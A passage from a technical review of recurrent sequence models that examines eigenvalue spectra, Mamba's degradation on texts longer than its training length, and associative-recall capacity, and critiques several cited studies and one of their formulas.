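| Linear Recurrent Unit | 68.9% | 86.1% | 40.1% | under 1.5% | 60.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 66.6% | 86.8% | 53.9% | over 99% | 40.1 |
| Linear attention | 44.7% | 63.7% | 40.9% | under 1.5% | 39.5 |
| Softmax attention | 32.8% | 62.1% | 39.7% | over 99% | 34.4 |
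| Norm attention | 48.7% | 66.4% | 41.5% | under 1.5% | 43.0 |

Rickenbach and colleagues fixed the depth and width for each task to keep the models comparable, and did not tune every combination for the best score. As a result, the Linear Recurrent Unit scored 20 points below Orvieto and colleagues' results on both CIFAR-10 and ListOps, so its spectra on those tasks come from models that had not learned them well.

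The recall scores may also understate how well some models recall. Rickenbach and colleagues describe the score as the percentage of output sequences that are correct. If all 64 answers in a sequence have to be right, a model that gets each one right 86% of the time would score 0.006%. Sieber and colleagues reported 84% to 86% accuracy for norm attention on recall with the same sequence length and number of pairs. Their setup differed in other ways, but a model reported as scoring "under 1.5%" could still recall most pairs.

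### Eigenvalues near one and near zero

For each layer, Rickenbach and colleagues plotted the share of eigenvalues in each range of magnitudes, before and after training. The eigenvalues in Mamba-2 and the attention models depend on the input, so the researchers averaged the plots over a batch of test sequences.

Rickenbach and colleagues regard the three Long Range Arena tasks as tests of long memory. On these tasks, the successful models avoided eigenvalues near zero and had a clear peak near one, in at least the first layer and often all layers. The attention models generally had eigenvalues both near zero and well above one, and performed worse. On ListOps, however, even the attention models avoided values near zero. Their explanation is that every token of a ListOps expression matters, so the models learn not to forget.

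Associative recall and WikiText showed the opposite pattern. Mamba-2 had some eigenvalues near zero and did well on both tasks. S4 and the Linear Recurrent Unit had few eigenvalues near zero and did badly, which the researchers attribute to a lack of selective forgetting.

A common cause could explain this second pattern. S4 and the Linear Recurrent Unit are fixed recurrences, so adding modes near zero would not let them choose which tokens to forget. Linear attention doesn't fit the pattern well. Its spectrum largely kept its initial shape, yet it predicted WikiText slightly better than Mamba-2.

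The first pattern depends on the researchers' advance judgment of which tasks need long memory. That judgment is doubtful for IMDb, since the Linear Recurrent Unit reached 89.4% on such reviews in Orvieto and colleagues' experiments with starting timescales below 10 steps. The claim about ListOps is also too strong, because a 9 inside a "max" operation determines its result regardless of the other digits. Four of the six models scored only about 40% on ListOps, so their spectra can't show what solving it requires.

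The researchers also define long memory very broadly in their summary plots. They count eigenvalues between 0.7 and 1 as retention and those between 0 and 0.5 as forgetting. A mode at 0.7 has a timescale of 2.8 steps, compared with 1,000 for one at 0.999. On a 1,000-pixel image, only the second could carry information about a pixel from the top to the bottom.

Each of these plots has only six points per task, one for each model. The correlation is clearest on CIFAR-10, where the three weakest models have the largest share of small eigenvalues. But all three are attention models, so the plot may show little more than a difference between attention and the other designs. In its conference abstract, *Task-Level Insights from Eigenvalues across Sequence Models* states only that spectral signatures "correlate with task requirements", which is closer to what the comparison supports.

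### How far the eigenvalues moved

S4's eigenvalue magnitudes were mostly between 0.5 and 1 before training and peaked sharply around 1 afterward, across tasks and layers. The Linear Recurrent Unit's magnitudes started close to 1 and often drifted away during training, most of all on CIFAR-10 and ListOps, the two tasks on which it fell far short of its published accuracy. The spectra of Mamba-2 and softmax attention also changed substantially.

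In *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, by contrast, S4D's magnitudes were almost 1 before and after training on Pathfinder. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. With the standard settings, S4D starts with magnitudes between 0.951 and 0.9995, which also lie between 0.5 and 1. A move from 0.96 to 0.998 could therefore be obvious in a histogram with narrow bars near 1 but invisible on an axis from 0 to 1. Rickenbach and colleagues also plotted the eigenvalues in the complex plane, where S4's shift was less pronounced than the Linear Recurrent Unit's.

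Some of the disagreement may be real. If many of S4's modes did start near 0.5, with a timescale of 1.4 steps, training could move them much farther. The studies also used different versions of S4, and Rickenbach and colleagues didn't test Pathfinder.

The eigenvalues' movement during training doesn't seem to matter much for accuracy, since S4D lost little or no accuracy when a good starting spectrum was frozen. S4's eigenvalues moved toward one even on associative recall and WikiText, where forgetting is supposed to help, so the movement looks more like a general effect of training S4 than an adaptation to each task.

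### Changing the architecture

Rickenbach and colleagues next changed parts of the models and observed the effects on the spectra and scores. These experiments are more informative than the comparison between models because most of the architecture stays the same.

The researchers first added a gate to the attention models. The gate computes a number from the layer's input and multiplies the layer's output by it, so the model can suppress information without changing the state. With the gate, the eigenvalues on IMDb moved away from zero and toward one. They infer that the gate now selected information, which left the recurrence free to store it.

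On ListOps, by contrast, small eigenvalues appeared where there had been none, for example in the first layer of softmax attention, yet all three attention models improved. If near-zero eigenvalues harm a task in which every token matters, accuracy should have fallen.

Adding a convolution before each layer mixes each token with its neighbors. In softmax attention on IMDb, this moved eigenvalues toward zero, the opposite direction from the gate, and accuracy on IMDb rose for all the models tested. Rickenbach and colleagues argue that the convolution supplies local context, so the recurrence has less to remember. That is plausible, but if movement in either direction can help on the same task, the direction alone doesn't predict much.

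The convolution's clearest effect was on associative recall. Softmax attention and Mamba-2 needed two layers without it, the first with more eigenvalues near one and the second with more near zero. Adding the convolution made a single layer of mostly small eigenvalues enough. This suggests that a layer's spectrum depends on what the rest of the network already does, as S4D's kernels did in the models of source code.

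For Mamba-2, the researchers replaced the input-dependent step size in the transition matrix with a constant but let the input weights vary. With this change, all eigenvalues stayed near one on ListOps, and the model performed much like S4. Ordinary Mamba-2 had also scored within two points of S4, although its eigenvalues varied strongly from input to input. Most of that variation was evidently unnecessary for this accuracy.

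The researchers also tried to control the spectrum of norm attention by changing the function that computes its normalizer. The effect on the eigenvalues follows almost directly from the function's shape. Suppose its input is 3 at one token and 5 at the next. The table shows the resulting eigenvalue for three functions, next to the accuracies Sieber and colleagues measured for them in their earlier study.

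| Normalizer | Eigenvalue when its input goes from 3 to 5 | Image accuracy | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.14 | 36.0% | 85.9% |
| Softplus | 0.61 | 35.3% | 84.3% |
| Sigmoid | 0.96 | 35.8% | 84.7% |

Rickenbach and colleagues found the same order in trained models. The exponential function gave the most selective spectra, softplus was in between, and the sigmoid kept eigenvalues close to one. In their models, which also had a convolution, sigmoid and softplus improved the results on IMDb and CIFAR-10. In the earlier study by Sieber and colleagues, the three functions differed by less than two points on either task. That study did not plot spectra for these runs, but if the functions shaped them in the same way, models with very different spectra performed about equally well.

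The strongest evidence against inferring performance from the spectrum comes from pretrained models. Amos, Berant and Gupta greatly improved the Long Range Arena scores of softmax-attention models by pretraining them to reconstruct corrupted inputs. Rickenbach and colleagues examined such models for CIFAR-10 and IMDb and found that their spectra closely resembled those of the group's own softmax models, which performed much worse. Eigenvalues near zero or above one therefore don't explain why attention did so badly on these tasks. Rickenbach and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model to forget at the right moments.

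### The order of the factors

A histogram can't show whether forgetting happens at the right moments because it discards the order of the eigenvalues. Suppose a mode stores something from each of 100 tokens, with a retention factor of 0.99 at 99 of them and 0.001 at the other. The histogram is the same wherever the small factor occurs, but its position determines what the mode retains at the end, because almost everything stored before it is lost.

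| Position of the small factor | Tokens of which more than a third remains |
|---|---|
| Token 1 | all 100 |
| Token 51 | the last 50 |
| Token 100 | only the last one |

A small factor at token 1 has nothing to erase, but the same factor at token 100 erases everything except the newest input. Averaging over many test sequences, as the study does, doesn't recover the order of the factors. A model that resets its state just before an important passage can have the same histogram as one that resets it just after.

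Plotting cumulative retention instead would solve this for Mamba-2. S4 and the Linear Recurrent Unit don't have the problem, since their factors are the same at every token. The products would not help for attention because the normalizers cancel, so it makes more sense to look at the attention weights themselves.

### Masking pixels by eigenvalue

In one experiment, Rickenbach and colleagues did track where each eigenvalue occurs. Their norm-attention model with a convolution classified 61.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and they selected images from those it got right (890 according to the main text, 790 according to the appendix). In each image, they painted the same number of pixels gray in three ways: pixels with low eigenvalues in the first layer, pixels with eigenvalues close to one in all heads of that layer, or random pixels.

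Masking the pixels with eigenvalues near one caused about five times as many errors as masking those with low eigenvalues. The pattern was the same whether the masked pixels were made white, made black or inverted. Rickenbach and colleagues propose using eigenvalues to measure how important each input is, since calculating them requires no retraining.

The difference in errors is large, but the recurrence doesn't support their explanation that the influence of a pixel with a low eigenvalue should fade quickly. The eigenvalue at token t multiplies the state from before token t, so a low value shrinks the traces of earlier pixels but not the new pixel's contribution. In Mamba, a low retention factor often goes with a strong new input, which would suggest the opposite ranking. In norm attention, a pixel's effect on the layer's later outputs doesn't depend on its own normalizer because of the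 cancellation.

Other explanations are possible. An eigenvalue near one means the normalizer hardly changed from the previous pixel. Pixels with such eigenvalues may often lie in smooth areas, where masking could leave large, conspicuous patches. A low eigenvalue means the normalizer has risen sharply, which shrinks the layer's output at that pixel. Comparing the eigenvalue ranking with one based on the contrast between neighboring pixels would help separate these effects from memory.

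### Different spectra for the same task

Training the same network on a task many times tests more directly whether the task determines the spectrum. Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, did this with nonlinear networks of 50 units. In three of the tasks, the network receives brief pulses on two inputs and then must hold its output high or at zero, following the logical rule AND, OR or XOR. In the fourth, a flip-flop, a pulse on one input switches the output on and a pulse on the other switches it off. Jarne trained more than 20 networks for each task and each of two kinds of random starting matrix.

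In the trained networks, most eigenvalues stayed inside the unit circle, much as they had started, but a few moved outside. In a linear recurrence, these would make the state grow without limit. Here the tanh activation stops the growth, and the network settles into a lasting pattern of activity that serves as its memory. A real eigenvalue usually produces constant activity, and a complex pair produces a steady oscillation.

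Networks trained on the same task differed in which eigenvalues left the unit circle. For AND and XOR, more than 70% of networks had at least three outside, usually a real one and a complex pair, while about 10% had only real ones. Constant and oscillating solutions were equally accurate. On the OR task, the eigenvalues outside the circle also depended on the starting matrix. Independent random weights mostly led to a single real one, while an orthogonal matrix, whose eigenvalues all lie exactly on the circle, mostly led to a real one and a complex pair.

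The tasks did set a minimum, because a network needs at least one real eigenvalue or complex pair outside the circle for each state it has to hold. One is enough for OR, since any pulse leads to the same high output. AND and XOR also require a state in which the output stays at zero after a pulse.

Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained networks of 100 units to report the sign of a pulse after a learned delay, to choose the delay according to the pulse's strength, or to add up a noisy signal over time. They report that eigenvalue spectra reflect computational demands, with eigenvalues more spread out and farther from the unit circle in tasks that involved timing or adding up a signal.

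But in the same study, networks solved the same task in different ways. Some measured a delay by counting cycles of an oscillation, while others used activity that slowly rose or decayed, and both kinds performed about equally well. Orthogonal starting matrices again made oscillations more likely. Only the tasks that required adding up a signal consistently produced oscillating networks.

The two studies are compatible if a task limits the spectrum without determining it. A harder task may need more eigenvalues outside the circle, or ones farther out, but the starting matrix and the course of training influence which ones the network uses. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* similarly describes training as pulling a few outlying eigenvalues away from a random bulk. In a 50-unit network with three such outliers, 94% of the eigenvalues in a histogram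 would belong to the bulk, which carries little information about the task.

Inferring the task from the spectrum is much less reliable. An OR network that started from an orthogonal matrix typically has one real outlier eigenvalue and a complex pair of outliers, as an AND network does, so you can't tell from the spectrum alone which rule it learned.

These results don't carry over directly to S4 or Mamba, where an eigenvalue outside the unit circle would indicate a fault rather than a memory. But linear recurrences show a similar tolerance on some tasks. When the eigenvalues were frozen, the best scores for the five spectra in *Memory Determines Learning Direction* were within 1.2 points of one another on document retrieval but up to 19 points apart on images.

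## Mamba on texts longer than those it was trained on

Public Mamba models get much worse on texts well beyond their training length, although nothing in the recurrence limits the length of a text. A Mamba layer applies the same update at token 100,000 as at token 100, and its state stays the same size. Lu and colleagues measured the decline for a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on PG19, a collection of books. Perplexity was 9.5 on passages of 2,000 tokens, 25 at 8,000, 116 at 16,000 and 1,479 at 64,000. If each figure averages over the whole passage, the tokens between 16,000 and 32,000 and those between 32,000 and 64,000 each have a perplexity of about 3,500. A model with perplexity that high can barely use even the words just before the one it has to predict.

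Retrieval also fails on longer texts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stuffed Mamba* that all but the smallest Mamba-2 models retrieved a five-digit passkey almost perfectly within 8,000 tokens, but rarely or never beyond 16,000, even when the passkey was near the end of the text. Retrieval can decline more gradually. In *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026), a Mamba-based model trained on texts of 1,024 tokens retrieved 76% of passkeys at 2,000 tokens and 22% at 16,000, compared with 12% and 0% for an attention-based model.

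Researchers disagree about whether such models forget too much, forget too little or reach states that they never met in training.

### Too much forgetting

*DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024) gave the first explanation. Cumulative retention depends on the sum of the step sizes, and a longer text adds more terms to that sum. A layer whose memory just covers 2,000 tokens therefore loses the beginning of a 16,000-token text before it reaches the end.

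Ben-Kish and colleagues calculated the sum for each layer of a Mamba-130M they had trained to retrieve passkeys from 2,000-token texts. In most layers the sum started large and grew in proportion to length, which does little harm because those layers only combine nearby tokens. In layers 16 and 17 it started small and grew exponentially. Yamamoto and colleagues later singled out the same two layers. The small starting sums support the earlier estimate that these layers have small step sizes.

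If step sizes didn't depend on the length of the text, their sum would grow only in proportion to that length. The sum grows exponentially, so the steps in these layers must get larger in long texts, presumably because the layers below pass on unfamiliar values. This suggests that something else goes wrong before retention is lost, and the loss could be a symptom of it.

Three remedies try to keep the sum of step sizes closer to what the model had in training:

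- DeciMamba drops the tokens with the smallest average Δ before they reach the layers with the longest range. This shortens the text more than it shortens the sum. If step sizes followed an exponential distribution, keeping the top eighth of the tokens would still leave 38% of the sum.
- *LongMamba* (2025) first sorts channels by their cumulative decay over the training length. In the slow ("global") channels, it skips tokens with small Δ, so that the state neither decays nor takes in anything new. It leaves the fast channels alone.
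- MambaExtend keeps every token but multiplies Δ by a constant, which it calibrates for each layer on a few long samples. A constant below 1 slows forgetting.

Lu and colleagues point out that some of MambaExtend's calibrated constants are above 1, which speeds up forgetting. This is hard to explain if Mamba does poorly on longer texts because it forgets too much.

A more basic objection is that too much forgetting can explain the loss of distant information, but not a perplexity in the thousands. A layer that forgets too fast acts like one with a short window. It would lose a passkey from the start of a long text, but it should still retrieve one near the end and predict the next word about as well as it does in a short text.

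### The size of the state

Lu and colleagues blame the spectrum of A instead. They argue that eigenvalues near 1 make the state explode on long inputs and that eigenvalues near 0 make it vanish. Their main theorem concerns a fixed diagonal recurrence, hₜ = Λhₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, with independent random inputs and eigenvalues drawn uniformly between λmin and λmax. It gives the expected squared norm of the state after infinitely many steps, as a multiple of the expected squared norm of Bx:

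ln[(1 − λmin²)/(1 − λmax²)] / [2(λmax − λmin)]

This formula is wrong. Each mode's variance is 1/(1 − λ²) times that of its input, as derived in the opening section, so the multiple should be the average of 1/(1 − λ²) over the interval:

(artanh λmax − artanh λmin)/(λmax − λmin)

where artanh λ = ½ ln[(1 + λ)/(1 − λ)]. The printed formula is the average of λ/(1 − λ²), with an extra λ in the numerator. That factor belongs in Orvieto and colleagues' formula for eigenvalues spread evenly over a ring, where larger magnitudes cover more area, but not in one for eigenvalues drawn uniformly from an interval.

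| Eigenvalues between | Correct multiple | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 0 and 0.9 | 1.64 | 0.92 |
| 0 and 0.99 | 2.67 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 and 0.999 | 23.5 | 23.0 |

The two integrands differ by 1/(1 + λ), which lies between ½ and 1, so the printed formula is always too low by an amount in that range. The error hardly matters when all eigenvalues are near 1, but for small eigenvalues it leads to the wrong conclusion that the state vanishes. As the eigenvalues shrink, the printed formula tends to 0, while the correct one tends to 1 because the state always contains the newest input in full.

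In an appendix, Lu and colleagues derive the correct general formula but again reach a limit of zero, because they hold the probability density of the eigenvalues fixed while the interval shrinks. The density has to rise as the interval narrows so that the probabilities still add up to 1. With this correction, the limit is again 1.

The other conclusion, that the norm grows without limit as λmax approaches 1, still holds. The growth is slow: for eigenvalues between 0 and λmax, making the gap between λmax and 1 ten times smaller adds only about 1.15 to the multiple. For any fixed λmax below 1, the norm settles at a finite value, so the theorem doesn't imply that the state keeps growing as the text gets longer.

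Lu and colleagues also measured the state norms of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on PG19 and on ProofPile, a collection of mathematical texts. The table shows the largest norm in any layer.

| Text length (tokens) | ProofPile | PG19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 131 | 159 |
| 2K | 175 | 161 |
| 4K | 893 | 166 |
| 8K | 1,331 | 876 |
| 16K | 1,142 | 1,241 |
| 32K | 1,131 | 1,202 |
| 64K | 1,158 | 1,243 |

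The norms level off, as they should in a stable recurrence, but first they rise faster than the theorem allows. On PG19, the norm grows fivefold between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. In a fixed recurrence, doubling the length raises a mode's typical size by at most a factor of √2 if the inputs are independent, and by at most a factor of 2 if the input is constant. The inputs, the step sizes or both must therefore have changed, and the theorem doesn't explain why because it covers only fixed recurrences.

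The timing suggests some link between the norm of the state and the failure. On PG19, the norm stops growing at about 16,000 tokens, and the perplexity of later stretches seems to stop rising at the same point. Either could cause the other, or both could result from the same change in the inputs.

### Scaling A or scaling Δ

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues scale A instead of Δ, and calibrate the scaling constants with MambaExtend's procedure. The retention factor is exp(ΔA), so multiplying either Δ or A by s has the same effect on retention, changing the factor to exp(sΔA). But in the released code, the new input enters the state as ΔBx, so scaling Δ also scales the input term, while scaling A doesn't.

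Given the same inputs, the state under Δ-scaling is exactly s times the state under A-scaling at every token. This also holds for the exact zero-order hold. Scaling Δ is therefore equivalent to scaling A and then multiplying the recurrence's output by s. The table gives an example for a mode with A = −1, Δ = 0.01 and s = ¼, with sizes relative to the original mode.

| | Original | A × ¼ | Δ × ¼ |
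|---|---|---|---|
| Timescale (tokens) | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Amount written per token | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| State under a constant input | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Typical state under white noise | 1 | 2 | ½ |

Lengthening the memory by scaling A enlarges the state, while lengthening it by scaling Δ leaves the state the same size or shrinks it. If scaling A works better, that doesn't show that the spectrum of A is the root cause, because the retention factors depend only on the product ΔA.

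It is also unclear what Lu and colleagues scaled. They describe their method as compressing large eigenvalues and inflating small ones. Multiplying A by a single positive constant can't do this, because it moves all the eigenvalues in the same direction. According to their figure captions, however, the constant s multiplies log(A). This would change |A| to |A|ˢ, and a constant below 1 would pull every decay rate toward 1, as they describe. In that case, the two methods would change retention differently, and the equivalence above would not apply.

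They calibrated one constant per layer on 20 samples of each text length. On PG19, the perplexities were:

| Model | Scaled | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.4B | Δ | 3.83 | 3.55 | 5.31 | 1,648 |
| Mamba 1.4B | A | 4.13 | 6.88 | 14.94 | 19.13 |
| Mamba 2.8B | Δ | 3.63 | 5.25 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Mamba 2.8B | A | 5.63 | 8.94 | 12.75 | 40.0 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | Δ | 3.44 | 5.00 | 14.94 | 27.5 |
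| Mamba-2 1.3B | A | 3.44 | 3.28 | 4.03 | 4.72 |

For the original Mamba, scaling Δ works better than scaling A up to 16,000 tokens but worse at 64,000. For Mamba-2, scaling A is clearly better from 16,000 tokens on. Comparisons with the unmodified models are less trustworthy, because both kinds of calibration cut the Mamba-2 model's perplexity from 9.5 to about 4.4 even at 2,000 tokens, where length was not yet a problem. Calibrating a few dozen constants is unlikely to cause such a large drop, so perplexity may have been measured differently for the calibrated models.

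For passkey retrieval, Lu and colleagues trained the constants on 4,096-token examples and froze the rest of the model. Scaling Δ worked slightly better in the smaller Mamba models, while scaling A worked better in the larger ones and nearly always in Mamba-2. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 averaged 8.8 points unmodified, 13.6 with Δ scaled and 15.0 with A scaled.

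A simpler experiment by Lu and colleagues is more informative about the cause. They applied the same constant, 2 or 3, in every layer of that 2.7-billion-parameter model, and this stopped its perplexity on long ProofPile texts from exploding. If the constant multiplied A itself, it cut every timescale to a half or a third, and the model improved because its memory decayed faster.

### Too little forgetting

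Chen and colleagues reach the same diagnosis by a different method, tracking how much of the first token's contribution survives in Mamba-2. In three of the first eight heads of layer 38, more than 99.7% remained after 8,000 tokens. If the decay rate is constant, this corresponds to a timescale of about 2.7 million tokens, so the summed step sizes in these heads are far too small to erase that contribution.

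Old content interferes with retrieval. A head can keep stored items fully separate only if their input weights B are orthogonal, and a state of fixed size has a limited number of orthogonal directions. Once the head stores more items than that, reading one also picks up traces of others, and these traces accumulate unless the head forgets them.

To test this, Chen and colleagues made a trained model forget more without retraining it. One method multiplied every B by 0.75 and every retention factor by 0.9999, which caps the timescale at 10,000 tokens. Another subtracted from the current state whatever remained of the state r tokens earlier, leaving only the contribution of the last r tokens. Both reduced the loss on long texts, but the first worsened predictions on short texts.

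"Stuffed Mamba" argues that the model never learns to forget because its state can hold everything in its training texts, so forgetting brings no benefit. As a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 was trained on 512-token texts, its passkey retrieval improved within 512 tokens but got worse beyond that length. The training length needed for robust forgetting grew linearly with the size of the state.

*Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) found that, for images, Mamba models trained on long sequences did worse on short ones, which suggests that Mamba adapts its processing to the lengths it encounters in training. Starting each input with a token that encodes its length improved results within the trained range of lengths but worsened generalization to lengths outside it.

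### States the model never saw

A model that is trained on 2,048-token texts and starts each one from an empty state learns to use only the states that arise within 2,048 tokens. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose that models fail on longer texts because those texts produce states unlike any in training. They call this the unexplored states hypothesis.

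Effective Remembrance measures how much the beginning of a text affects a model's predictions near its end. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's next-word probabilities with and without the early tokens, so a value of 0 means that those tokens make no difference. At 8,192 tokens, four times the training length, removing the first tokens substantially changed the predictions of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, so the model had not forgotten them.

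They then trained the official Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with different starting states.

| Starting state | Effect on long texts |
|---|---|
| Random noise with the same variance everywhere | slight improvement at 370M parameters, none at 780M or 1.3B |
| Random noise matched to each head's typical final state | large improvement at 370M and 780M, failure at 1.3B |
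| Final state of an unrelated text ("state passing") | success at all sizes, up to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | success at all sizes, up to 32,000 tokens |

The closer the starting states were to real ones, the better the method worked, as the hypothesis predicts. Training for 500 steps on 2,000-token texts was enough to handle texts of 128,000 tokens. In a 30-million-parameter model, *LongSSM* (2024) had earlier found a weaker benefit from starting with the previous state.

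These experiments are also evidence against the size of the state as the cause of failure on long texts. After state passing, the model handled long texts even though its state norm was larger than the original model's at almost every position. Its norm stayed roughly constant beyond the training length, whereas in the original 130-million-parameter model the spread of the state's values nearly doubled between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.

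The hypothesis also explains why more training can make a model worse on long texts. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on 1,024-token texts began to fail on longer ones only after training on more than 7.5 times the amount of data usually considered optimal for its size. Under the hypothesis, the model had not yet specialized in the states of short texts earlier in training. Chen and colleagues' 512-token experiment fits this explanation as well as their own.

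Performance on long texts may also depend on how well the training signal reaches distant steps of the recurrence, not only on whether the states are familiar from training. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) improves this signal and reports lower loss in all 14 of its language-modeling tests, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. Passing a state on from one text to the next doesn't provide the signal, because the gradient stops where the new text begins.

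### Hybrid models

Many recent language models combine recurrent layers with attention, which can fail on long texts for different reasons. Most attention layers encode a token's position by rotating its query and key, and texts beyond the training length produce rotations that did not occur in training. *From Collapse to Control* (Shen, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse of hybrid Mamba models to uncontrolled growth of the state and to uneven contributions from components with different ranges. Its method, Universal Position Interpolation, rescales both the cumulative decay in unstable Mamba components and the rotation frequencies in attention. The method needs a few extra passes through the model but no training, and it extended several models from 4,000 tokens to as many as 64,000.

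Because it changes both kinds of layer, its success doesn't show how much of the failure came from Mamba. By contrast, the Mamba-2 hybrids in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) used attention without position encoding and continued to work beyond their training length.

The recurrent layers can still limit how well a hybrid handles long texts. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) compared hybrids whose attention also had no position encoding. Those with gated recurrent layers did worse beyond the training length than those with sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 128 tokens. When Liu and colleagues restricted the recurrent layers to a window too, the hybrid retrieved every target in a simple search task at 64,000 tokens, 16 times its training length. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the recurrent layers worked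 better when they could not retain old content.

### Which tests separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about a text far beyond the training length.

| Proposed cause | Recent tokens | Removing the earliest tokens | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much forgetting | still usable | changes nothing | slower decay |
| State too large in norm | hard to read | helps | a smaller state |
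| Too little forgetting | masked by old content | helps | faster decay |
| Unfamiliar states | hard to read | helps | training from realistic states |

In Mamba-2, the failure to retrieve recent passkeys and the strong influence of early tokens both suggest that excessive forgetting is not the main cause. Excessive forgetting may still contribute in the original Mamba, where Ben-Kish and colleagues saw retention collapse in two important layers. The state passing results suggest that the norm alone is not the cause either.

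Perplexity is a poor way to compare remedies, since a model can predict most words from recent context. In *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a variant of Mamba-2 that adjusts Δ to suppress decay. Its average perplexity was slightly better than LongMamba's (13.0 against 13.7), but its LongBench score was worse (9.6 against 13.7). It is more useful to test whether a model can retrieve passkeys placed at different depths in the text. Missing only the early ones suggests excessive forgetting, but if the model also misses late ones, forgetting cannot be the only cause.

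The last two explanations in the table are the hardest to separate. A sliding window removes old content, but it also returns the state to one that resembles those in training. State passing is ambiguous in the same way, because starting a model from the state left by an unrelated text may also train it to forget that text. Repeating state passing with A and the weights that produce Δ frozen would help separate the two explanations. If the model still learned to handle long texts, it could not have done so by changing its decay rates or the rule that sets its step sizes, so unfamiliar states would be the more likely explanation. If it failed, comparing cumulative retention before and after ordinary state passing would show whether the successful models had learned to forget faster.

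## Associative recall: keeping information and retrieving it

In a typical recall task, a model reads pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7 and must answer 3 when B appears again. A timescale describes only how long the layer retains the pair, but the layer must also keep the pair separable from everything else in the state and read out the right value when the key returns.

### A sum that never fades

A single mode with eigenvalue 1 and input weight 1 has the update hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, so its timescale is infinite. After the inputs 3 and 5, it holds 8 for as long as later inputs are zero. But it would also hold 8 after 5 and 3, or after 2 and 6, so no output weight can recover the inputs.

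A second mode with eigenvalue 1 helps if the input weights depend on the key, as they can in Mamba. Storing 3 with weights (1, 0) and 5 with weights (0, 1) gives the state (3, 5). Output weights (1, 0) then return 3, and (0, 1) return 5. A layer that uses output weights (1, 1) for every query returns 8 each time, although its state contains both values.

Storing 4 under a third key with weights (0.6, 0.8) changes the state to (5.4, 8.2). The first key then returns 5.4 instead of 3, and the third returns 9.8 instead of 4. Two modes can't hold three arbitrary values. Both eigenvalues were 1 when recall worked and were still 1 when it failed.

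### How many pairs fit

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, work out the capacity of a simplified Mamba whose transition matrix is the identity, so stored information does not decay. The short convolution places each key next to the value that follows it. The layer then stores the pair using input weights computed from the key. When the key appears again, the layer computes matching output weights to retrieve the value. The input and output weights each have N entries per token, and the value vectors have D entries. When the vocabulary size V is much larger than both N and D, the stored pairs interfere with one another. Chen and colleagues blamed this interference for Mamba-2's failures on long texts.

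Random unit vectors give a rough size for the leak. Two different keys overlap by about 1/√N, and a stored value overlaps with a wrong candidate by about 1/√D. The leaks from F stored pairs have random signs, so together they come to about √(F/(ND)). The correct value scores about 1 and has to beat the largest of V noisy scores, which is about √(2 ln V) times the typical one. Recall therefore works when, roughly,

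ND > 2F·ln V

The full formula adds a task-dependent constant and a term for errors in decoding the value. Koren and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so however the pairs are stored, the required state grows linearly with the number of pairs and logarithmically with the vocabulary size.

Trained layers behave much like this. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) tested plain linear attention, whose state is a running sum of key-value products with every eigenvalue equal to 1. It retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state with a vocabulary of 8,192, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. Scaling with the logarithm of vocabulary size would give a rise from 32 to 37. Changing the number of parameters at a fixed state size had much less effect. Capacity here is therefore related to the number of eigenvalues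 rather than their values.

The ratio predicts that one layer with the state size of a small language model can hold about 3,600 pairs. Given 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens, linear attention retrieved 3,018 and DeltaNet, a delta-rule layer, retrieved 3,442. In smaller tests, layers with decay approached the capacity of those without it but learned more slowly. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) reports that recurrent designs differ in recall only when the state is small. With ample state, every design tested solved every setting.

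Ordinary language models seem to use little of this capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters and measured their loss on the second appearance of rare tokens in a text, at least 512 tokens after the first. The recurrent models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than that of softmax attention when the preceding token was also the same as before, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher when it was different. The recurrent models thus fell furthest behind when there was an exact cue for looking up the earlier mention. Fading may also contribute, since the gap with a matching cue was only 0.13 to 0.24 nats at shorter distances.

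For the last 20% of training, they repeated sentences within the context and gave more weight to tokens that long context makes easier to predict. With these changes, the models matched ordinarily trained attention models on rare word pairs repeated at long distances, but became slightly worse at general language modeling. The state was no larger than before, so its size can't have caused the original gap. The models with decay may have learned to forget more slowly, to read more accurately, or both. Comparing cumulative retention before and after the change would show how much of the gain came from slower forgetting.

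### The recency bound

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, argue that retention is a fundamental problem too. They measure how strongly the token at position s influences the output at position t by the size of the derivative of one with respect to the other. If every retention factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, this influence is at most a constant times

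exp(−κ(t − s))

where κ is of the order of ln(1/A_max) and A_max is the largest retention factor of any mode at any token. The bound follows from cumulative retention, here a product of t − s factors no larger than A_max, and it applies to Mamba too.

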